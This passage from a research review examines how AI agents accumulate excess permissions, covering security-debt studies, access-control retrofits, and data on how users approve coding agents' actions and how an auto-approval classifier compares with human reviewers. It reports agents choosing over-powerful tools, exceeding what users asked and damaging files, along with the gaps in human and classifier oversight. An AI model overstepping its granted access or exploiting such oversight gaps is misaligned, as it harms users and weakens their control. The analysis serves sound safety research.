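Other counts of agent tools are harder to interpret. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 servers and found 1,438 that call network functions and 1,237 that call operating system functions. Some tools need such access, as a web-search tool needs the network, so these counts measure what the servers can reach, not how much of that access is excessive. Tenable, which also sells security products, found in its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) that 18% of organisations had given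 seriously excessive permissions to roles that Amazon's AI services could take on. This figure is far below the others in this section, probably because it covers only severe excess and only one provider.

### Why additions outpace removals

People who ask for access usually have a stalled project and a date by which they need it. Excess access doesn't stall anyone's project, so nobody asks for its removal or sets a deadline for it. As a result, companies never revoke permissions they granted to unblock a project, fix a fault or run a report, according to Oso. Dark Reading explains that people also request more access than they need at the start so they won't have to ask again.

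Bundling permissions makes the imbalance worse. In Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), over 80% of access to business software came through static profiles, which are fixed bundles of permissions that many users share. Suppose 200 salespeople share a profile and one of them needs to export customer records. An administrator can add the export permission in a minute at that person's request, but all 200 can then export records. Before removing it, a careful administrator would have to check that none of them needs it. Cyera and Oso found that most organisations gave around 5% of users administrative access, but in some environments the share was nearly 30%.

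An agent can gain abilities without anyone requesting them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that almost all applications that host agents automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. If an update to a code server adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can use it immediately, provided its token allows deletion. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, claims that servers request additional scopes for new features and never give up the old ones when features are removed. It gives no count, and "never" is surely too strong, but the claim fits Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people complain when they have too little access but not when they have too much.

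Old credentials provide some evidence of growth over time. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracked access keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, among thousands of its customers. The share of Amazon cloud users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google's equivalent accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. An old key may be in use every day, so these figures measure failure to replace credentials, not growth in unused permissions. Accumulation also isn't inevitable, since the share in Microsoft's cloud fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% in 2026.

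Datadog's figures also show that the use of long-lived keys depends heavily on the default. Microsoft's service for hosting AI models creates these keys by default for every new resource, and 97% of the organisations that use it keep that setting. On Amazon's equivalent service, only 17% of organisations use long-lived keys.

### Is unused access cheap to remove?

Cyera argues that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing", since withdrawing a permission nobody uses should break nothing. That is probably right most of the time for the accounts of people who never open an application, which implies that much of the excess access persists because nobody gets round to removing it. The argument is weaker for active accounts, because an administrator has to decide which permissions are unneeded from a record of recent activity.

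Suppose an agent prepares a company's annual tax filing, for which it needs write access to one set of accounts. An administrator picks a day and removes every permission that does not appear in the last 90 days of logs. The chance that the filing falls within the log is

90 / 365 ≈ 25%

so three times out of four, the administrator removes a permission that the job needs. The failure comes four and a half months later on average, by which time few people will remember the clean-up.

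A standing rule is worse than a single clean-up because it breaks the tax job every year. If the company automatically removes any permission unused for 90 days, the tax permission disappears nine months before each filing. GitHub removes personal tokens after a year without use. A rule like that would keep the tax job working as long as it never ran late, but it would also leave access that nobody needs open to attackers for a year.

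The clean-up still looks excellent to an administrator who counts permissions. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 permissions. It uses 20 of them every week and another eight once a year each, in separate jobs spread evenly over the year. The log will contain the 20 and, on average, two of the eight. The administrator then removes the other 978. The agent never uses 972 of those, so more than 99% of the removals are correct. But the other six removals break six of the eight annual jobs, so the head of finance has reason to be nervous even though Cyera is right about nearly all the permissions.

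The harm from removing a permission that is still needed depends on how quickly someone can restore it. If the tax job fails in the morning and an administrator can fix it by lunch, the company should accept the failure in exchange for having 972 fewer permissions. But the company may decide never to remove unused permissions again if the job fails overnight on the day of the deadline.

When GitHub released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends minimal permissions, it warned that narrowing the token's permissions could break workflows that "just work" with full write access, and that it is easy to miss a permission in a complex workflow. When Moazen and colleagues compared the tool with their own monitor, they found three jobs in which GitHub's tool had failed to record a write permission that the job used during the test. A team that followed the tool's recommendations would have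 broken all three jobs.

Moazen and colleagues also checked directly whether unused permissions were unneeded, which is rare. They found ten cases in which an analysis of an action's code listed a permission, or a level of access, that the action had not used when they ran it. After inspecting the code, they concluded that the action would never need it in six cases and would need it only in some circumstances in the other four. For example, one action opens a pull request only if the job has changed some files. Ten cases are too few to support a general rate, but they show that you can't tell from a log of what an action used whether it will never need a permission or just didn't need it in that run.

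### An agent's log is a poorer guide than a program's

The action that sometimes opens a pull request is a fixed program, so someone can read its code to find out what it might do. Reading a general-purpose agent's code would not show which permissions it will need next month, because that depends on what people ask for. Parkinson and colleagues point out that its needs can change even during a task, as it discovers new things to do.

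Removing an agent's unused permissions can make later tasks fail, even if each permission is rarely needed. Suppose an agent performs 500 tasks in 90 days and has 50 permissions that are each needed for only one task in 1,000. Each of these permissions has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of being missing from the log, so pruning would remove around 30 of them. Each new task would then have a 3% chance of needing a removed permission, and about 15 tasks would fail over the next 90 days if nobody restored any. A fixed program that did the same job 500 times would keep every permission it needed, because it would have used them all.

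The numbers are invented, and the results would be better for an agent with a narrower job. An agent that only answers questions about holiday allowances might use every permission it needs within a week.

Agents' logs can also make unnecessary permissions look necessary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of the scenarios. A log would record those choices as legitimate use. An administrator who used the log to remove unused permissions would therefore keep some the agent doesn't need, and remove others it will need for tasks it hasn't been given yet.

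The timing of a clean-up therefore matters. A company can remove most of an employee's unused permissions with little risk before an agent inherits the account. After that, the agent may start using some of them, whether or not it needs to, and people may come to depend on the results for regular work.

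## Studies of security debt and of adding access control to old software

Software engineers studied postponed security work long before anyone ran AI agents, and they usually call it a debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 conference report. A team can deliver sooner by releasing code that isn't quite right, as if it had borrowed time. Every later change then takes longer until the team rewrites the code, and that extra time is the interest. A little debt does no harm if the team repays it quickly.

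The debt metaphor describes how teams take on broad access better than it describes what follows. A team that gives its agent an administrator role gets its pilot running today but has to clean up the access later. The interest on messy code is the extra work it causes every time programmers change it, so they notice it, whereas an over-broad token causes no extra work until something goes wrong. Martin Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, warns that the metaphor can mislead even for ordinary code, because shortcuts start to slow a team down within weeks. Fowler also asks whether a team took on its debt deliberately, and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Granting a broad role for a two-week pilot, with the removal date in the calendar, might be prudent. A developer who doesn't realise that a classic token covers 50 repositories has taken on debt without deciding to.

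### How much security debt organisations carry

The most widely quoted figures on security debt come from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which defines it as flaws known for more than a year. In its scans of 1.6 million applications, 82% of organisations had security debt, up from 74% a year earlier. The share with critical debt, meaning old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit, rose from 50% to 60%.

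The 82% figure sounds worse than it is because, as Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* explains, a single old flaw is enough to put an organisation in that group. Among applications in use for at least a year, 49% had security debt. If applications were independent of one another, an organisation with three such applications would have an 87% chance of having security debt in at least one.

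Veracode sells the kind of tools it recommends for finding and fixing flaws. It acknowledges that organisations are finding more flaws partly because they test more. Its scans examine applications, so they would not normally count an agent's over-broad token as a flaw.

The time to fix is more informative. Half of all flaws were closed within 243 days, slightly faster than the previous year's 252. If teams had gone on fixing flaws at that pace, very few would have survived for long, but many did:

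| Age of flaw | Still open if the pace stayed constant | Still open in Veracode's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 42% |
| 2 years | 12% | 28% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 10% |

Teams fixed 58% of flaws in the first year but only a third of the remainder in the second. They may have fixed the easy ones first, or stopped looking at flaws that had sat on a list for a year. The flaws may also have become harder to fix as more code came to rely on the parts that needed changing. Only this last explanation would support the idea that dependence makes controls hard to add, and the figures can't distinguish it from the other two.

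The slow repair of flaws in third-party components is weak evidence that dependence delays fixes. These flaws had a half-life of 358 days, almost four months longer than the overall figure. Veracode attributes part of the delay to libraries that an application uses only through another library. Updating the inner library can break the outer one, and the team may then have to rewrite its own code. However, a team may also be slow to fix other people's code because it has to wait for them to release a new version. Third-party components accounted for only 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt.

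Asking developers why they leave flaws in place would help separate these explanations. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) reports on 19 interviews with developers, architects and project managers in the German software industry. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) started from assumptions that security researchers make about everyday practice, then interviewed practitioners in fields such as insurance, logistics and car security. Interviews can reveal reasons that a scanner misses, but samples this small can't show how common each reason is. Neither study set out to follow particular flaws that a team had decided to leave.

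### How long flaws survive in the code

Veracode can start timing a flaw only when somebody finds it. Academic studies often start from when a programmer introduced it, so their figures include the years before anyone knew about it. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers gave security unusually high priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, then read old versions of the code to find when each first appeared.

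Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version also dated from the first, so this share doesn't show that the old code was worse than the new. Finding half of these original vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which suggests that the old code was slowly getting safer, although Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox. Both became more secure with age, though recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

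Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used a method that needs much less reading. They found the change that fixed each of 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. Then they looked up when programmers had last edited the lines around the fix, and used a weighted average of those dates to estimate when the vulnerability was introduced. For 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, the estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

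Flaws lasted about four years on average, ranging from two in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The average also rose by about 43 days a year. Flaws in security measures, a category that includes permissions and privileges, lasted 1,384 days on average, slightly less than the overall average of 1,501. Within individual projects, the type of flaw made no significant difference to how long it lasted. So mistakes in the code that checks permissions don't seem to last unusually long, though such mistakes are different from permissions that somebody chose to grant.

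Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes fit an exponential distribution well. This implies that a flaw that is eventually fixed has about a 22% chance of being fixed in the next year, however old it is. There is no sign here that age alone makes a flaw harder to fix, whereas repair does slow with age in Veracode's data on known flaws. An over-broad token is more like a known flaw, since anyone who opens the settings page can read its scopes. Slow discovery can explain much of a flaw's four-year lifetime in the code, but it is a poor explanation for a token that stays broad that long.

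### The claim that late fixes cost 100 times more

A popular argument for building security in early is that a fault can cost 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced almost every citation of this effect to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who wrote about it in 1976 and 1981. His cost curve used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, and the individual data points were never published. A later report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's was backed by real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

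Newer evidence was limited and mixed. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba reported late-to-early ratios of 117 and 137 to one for large projects, but did not give the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain minor defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in one.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. The developers had timed their work to the minute and recorded when each mistake entered the product and when they removed it. The median design mistake took 11 minutes to fix at the design review and 14 minutes during acceptance testing, the last stage before delivery. The median for coding mistakes rose from 10 minutes to 16. The only statistically significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 24 minutes to fix instead of 8 if they remained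 until programmers tested individual units of code. Some requirements mistakes also took two or three times as long to fix when found late, but the times varied so much that the difference could have been chance.

All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method designed to catch errors early and developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. The projects were also small, with a median length of 61 days, so the results may not apply to a huge system. A bigger problem here is that the data stop before delivery, when nobody outside the project depends on the software. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve was already rising steeply before delivery, so the absence of such a rise in their data counts against it. That is a good answer to Boehm, but it doesn't show what happens once people start using the product.

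I would therefore be wary of quoting the 100-fold figure about an agent's permissions.

The evidence for it is old and mostly impossible to check. That evidence covers the effort of repairing mistakes, which is only part of the burden of adding a restriction late.

### What a restriction takes away

A bug fix usually makes software do what its users already expected. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a study of how flaws enter and leave code, found that developers removed most of them by adding checks on inputs. Someone who types an ordinary name into a form won't notice that the form now rejects malicious code. Some program may have relied on the bug, as Hyrum's law suggests, but its author has little right to expect the bug to remain. Removing someone's write access to a repository is different, because it takes away something they had permission to use and may have used recently.

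The expected cost of a late restriction therefore has two parts:

C = F + n × p × r

Here F is the effort of making the change, n is the number of workflows, p is the share of them that break and r is the effort of repairing each broken one. Suppose the change takes 10 hours, 1% of workflows break and each repair takes four hours. The expected total effort is 10.2 hours with five workflows and 90 hours with 2,000. The change itself takes 10 hours in both cases, which is consistent with what Menzies and colleagues found, so the increase comes entirely from repairs.

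These numbers are invented, and the benefit of the restriction may also grow, because 2,000 workflows give an attacker more openings than five do. But the formula shows how both sides of the dispute over late fixes could be partly right, since delay may add little to the programmer's work but a lot to everyone else's.

### Retrofitting the X server

Some software has no access control to tighten, so engineers have to add it. A well-documented case is the X server, which draws windows and handles keyboard and mouse input on many Unix and Linux computers. Its designers wanted programs to cooperate and did not isolate them from one another, so one program could, for example, change the contents of another's window.

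The US National Security Agency started adding access control to the X server by hand in early 2003, and the work took about two years. Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha built tools to speed up such work and tried them on the same program (*Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement*, 2006).

Adding access control to old software starts with a list of sensitive operations, such as creating a window or reading input meant for another program. People have to write this list by discussing what needs protection. Ganapathy and colleagues used an existing list of 59 operations, 22 of which concerned windows.

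The next task is to find every place in the code that performs each operation. Just starting and stopping the server and one terminal window produced a record of 10,459 steps. The researchers narrowed this down by comparing records. For example, code that runs when a window opens but not when one closes is probably involved in creating windows. This left an average of about 15 functions to inspect for each operation. The method can miss code that did not run in any recorded session.

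A second tool then inserts a check before each operation. The check calls a component named the reference monitor, which determines whether the program may perform that operation on that window, and the operation runs only if the monitor permits it.

Someone also has to write the policy that the reference monitor applies. In one demonstration, the policy let users paste text copied from a secret window only into windows that were at least as secret. The operating system could not easily enforce this rule, because cutting and pasting are not distinct operations at that level. An older security extension for the X server could not enforce it for more than two levels of secrecy, because it divided programs only into trusted and untrusted.

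With the tools, finding the places and adding the checks took a few hours of manual work. Comparing this with the two years of the earlier effort overstates the time the tools saved, because Ganapathy and colleagues started from the list that effort had produced and dealt only with window operations. The checks slowed the server by 2% on average and 18% at worst.

The last step is to repair what the policy breaks, which the study barely addresses. The researchers ran their speed tests with a policy that allowed every request. They showed that their two demonstration policies stopped the intended attacks, but did not measure how many ordinary programs would fail under a policy that regularly refused requests. Their results suggest that checks can be installed with little overhead, but the effects of using them to refuse requests remain unknown.

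Manual retrofits can also leave gaps. Developers also took about two years to add similar checks to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, according to Ganapathy's doctoral defence slides of the same title. Other researchers later found operations that the checks did not cover, and cases in which an attacker could change something between the check and the operation it was supposed to protect.

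### Fedora's smaller policy

The kernel checks made it possible to run SELinux, which limits what each program may do, regardless of which user runs it. Fedora Core 2, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat and released in May 2004, came with a strict SELinux policy that tried to confine every program. The policy caused so many problems in testing that the developers left SELinux off by default.

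Six months later, Fedora Core 3 turned SELinux on by default with a "targeted" policy. This policy confined a few services, such as the web server, and left most other programs, including those users started themselves, as free as before. Later releases confined many more services, and the targeted policy is still Fedora's default.

The restriction was late and partial, as the fourth link predicts, but it has lasted more than 20 years and grown. It helped that the first services on the list did much the same job on every computer, so a few specialists could write one policy for everybody, which they could not have done for everything people do at their desks. Many of these services also accept requests from strangers over a network, so restricting them first made sense for security.

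### Which findings apply to agents

Installing the checks should be easier for an agent that acts only through a fixed set of tools. The GitHub MCP server names each of its roughly 40 tools and handles every call to them, so nobody has to search thousands of recorded steps to find where a file gets changed. This advantage disappears if one tool can do many things, as with database servers that let an agent write its own commands. If a check is given only "run a database command", it has much the same problem as the operating system beneath the X server, which could not easily tell a paste from other traffic.

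The figures on security debt apply less well to agents' access. Veracode attributes much of the backlog of unrepaired flaws to a shortage of programmers' time. An administrator can narrow a token's permissions in minutes, so F in the formula is small and that shortage can't be the main obstacle. If resistance to narrowing access is rational, it must come from the other term, the work that might break. For an agent whose tasks are unpredictable, p is particularly hard to estimate.

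That uncertainty also makes it hard to write a policy that lists everything a program may do. The X server's rule about pasting is more promising because people only have to decide where secret text must not go, without predicting what users will write or which windows they will open. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session can likewise be set without predicting the agent's tasks, though both rules will sometimes block legitimate work.

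Fedora's approach is harder to apply to agents because its first targets were both predictable and exposed to outsiders, and agents often have only one of these properties. An agent that answers staff questions about holiday allowances is easy to confine, but it may never read anything an outsider has written. A coding assistant that reads bug reports from the public is much more exposed, and its work changes from hour to hour. A company that started with its most predictable agents would leave the coding assistant until last. It might do better to restrict access by resource, for example by keeping every agent out of the payroll system while leaving access to ordinary repositories unchanged for now.

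## Usage records and experiments on approving agents' actions

Companies that run coding agents can record how people treat the agents' controls, so studies of this behavior don't have to rely on older software. Anthropic has published such records for its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code works on the user's own computer and, by default, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can save allow-rules, which approve some kinds of action in advance, or switch to bypass mode, which removes all prompts.

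### Freedom grows with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

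Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an interruption can't restore a file the agent has just deleted. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

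The doubling in automatic approval probably overstates how much a typical person changes. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Some individuals do change, though. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time.

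### What people wave through

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show negligence.

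Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with, since a developer can dislike a harmless approach.

Both explanations fit how people divide work with the agent. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When people are prompted to approve a single command, they therefore have to judge the part of the work they have just handed over.

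Ignoring such prompts may be reasonable. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a careful user spends almost three hours reading for each dangerous request. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who sometimes bypasses permissions straight away, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users have changed their settings so that they have fewer actions to approve. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of the rules were very broad. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing anything run through the programming language Python, which is almost equivalent in practice because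 a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The resulting damage is harder to estimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Those 80 cases are 28% of the reports, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. If users of other agents behave similarly, the reports don't by themselves show that automatic approval makes harm more likely.

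People who approve an agent's actions without close review may still be careful in other parts of their work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review is an established habit in software teams, while reviewing an agent's actions is new. Code review can also miss an action such as reading a password file, which may leave no trace in the code.

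### Depending on the agent and depending on its access

All this shows people removing a control, but not that their work depends on the access it restricted. The most direct evidence of dependence comes from an experiment that ran into trouble. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Starting in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

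Developers began to avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Lower pay may also have contributed, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour in its earlier study to $50, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The measured benefit was much less clear than the reluctance. Developers returning from the earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR expects the true benefit is larger, because developers withheld the tasks where they thought AI would help most. Still, some of the reluctance may be the kind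 of loss aversion Kahneman and colleagues found with coffee mugs.

METR's experiment took away the whole tool. It had no condition in which developers kept the agent but limited its access to one repository, so it can't show whether they would have minded that limit. A developer who refuses to work without an agent might be happy with a narrow token, at least until another task needs wider access.

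In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026, an AI classifier checks actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic reports that, among adopters on its plans for companies, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and busy teams may have switched first. Auto mode saves people from waiting and clicking, but it doesn't give the agent any new access tokens. Even if it caused the whole increase, the 25% would measure how much the prompts had slowed people down. A team could depend on working without prompts while having no use for most of the agent's permissions.

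Developers also say that limits would make them more willing to give agents permissions and autonomy. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant a permission if its scope was clearly bounded, and 82.2% if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. Users might therefore accept a firm limit more readily than repeated requests for approval. However, these developers stated their preferences when they weren't dealing with a failed build, and they might choose differently if they were.

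Limits on access may also get in the way of ordinary work. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. Each of these stops could lead to permission creep, because the user can grant either narrow or broad access. Anthropic doesn't report which users choose. The work may also be shifting towards tasks that need more access. Deploying, configuring and monitoring software, which often involves live systems, grew from 14% of sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026.

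None of these studies withdrew permissions from working agents to see what would fail.

### Testers and a classifier judge the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

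Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never caused anything dangerous to run. Testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one side caught, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

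| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Putting a tester behind the classifier would have helped very little. Together they would have caught 943 commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

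Testers did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of this decline. But even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can account for only a small part of the failure. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts when they arrived. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who approved quickly from the start.

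With 1,053 people, sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the study's design is a bigger concern. People working in a throwaway environment have little reason to protect it. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, and 30.8% of survey respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for developers working on code they care about. Each person also saw only one planted command, which isn't enough to distinguish people who never read prompts from people who read some of them.

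Anthropic was also testing its own product in the experiment, and the results supported a decision it wanted to make. It reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how many safe ones, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Its earlier account does give a false-alarm rate, but for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

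Records of real sessions offer some support for auto mode, but less than the percentages alone would suggest. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. If the safety system flagged auto mode more readily for minor problems, serious cases would make up a smaller share of its flagged sessions even if they were just as common overall.

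### Why other reviewers caught more

People do much better in some other tests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, on the developer blog scalex.dev, analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

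| Test | Bad requests | What reviewers knew | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Someone was evaluating them | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | Some commands were threats | 66% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions (39%) | The study was about working with an AI assistant | 59.6% |

The rarity of bad requests is a likelier explanation than their severity for the gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants, since people who see a bad request every few prompts have reason to keep looking. Severity can't explain the gap because Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while Yan's unrequested actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The wording may also matter, since Yan described each action in plain language, and a technical name can hide what a command does. In the game,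 players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved one that ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, even though the log just above the prompt showed it sending data to an outside server.

Vigilance also leads people to refuse safe requests. Players blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and in real work each such refusal would delay the agent needlessly. Neither test is a good guide to everyday use of a coding agent, where bad requests are rare and users aren't warned about them. Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the three in that respect.

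Yan's other two groups are more relevant to adding controls. In one, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred any doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. The same could happen in auto mode, which falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user may then approve an action that the classifier was right to block.

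In the last group, participants wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who had written no rules and approved every action individually. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people only for this group, and because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action no longer saw requests for it. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

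These participants had no history with the assistant, had built no workflows around it, and had nothing to lose by refusing. They still put off the decision to restrict it, and then mostly approved its actions. Evidently, people can be slow to restrict an assistant, and restrict it only partly, even when they don't depend on it.

### Whether mistakes make people stricter

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found limited support for the idea that people tighten access whenever an agent makes a mistake. If they did, broad access might correct itself. The researchers asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which of their data it could share. For each item, participants could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant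 also asked for data that the task didn't need.

When requests contained only necessary data, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once and 68% chose "never share" at least once. When requests included unnecessary data, those figures were 74.4% and 78.8%. The rise in "never share" is more convincing than the fall in "always share". Only five questions included unnecessary data, so participants had fewer chances to give any particular answer. That could by itself have lowered the figure for "always share", but it would have lowered the figure for "never share" too.

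So people do react to a suspicious request, at least after the warning that accompanied every question in this study. But the study compared different requests and did not track the same permission before and after an error, so it can't show whether people withdraw access they have already granted.

People also have to notice the mistake. Participants refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unneeded. Participants were much more guarded about sensitive items, and withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it.

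Working developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review agents' actions less carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

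Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. More likely, people who approve actions without checking them run into more trouble, or some way of working that the survey didn't measure is linked to both. Knowing about someone else's accident is also different from losing one's own files. But these results give no reason to expect that publicity about incidents will make users more careful with approval prompts.

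### A restrictive default that users loosened

Claude Code started with a strict default, and users loosened it themselves. In the usual story, a vendor ships a product with loose controls and has trouble tightening them later. Anderson's account of vendors racing for market share would predict that Anthropic won users over by leaving out the approval prompts, but it can hardly have done so when the prompts were on by default.

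The first of the four links, that early access is broad, is partly true here. An approved command runs with the user's own access to files and accounts, unless the user has set up a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps the agent away from everything else. The agent therefore had broad access from its first day, but it needed approval to use it. Removing the approval prompts let the agent use all of that access immediately without asking.

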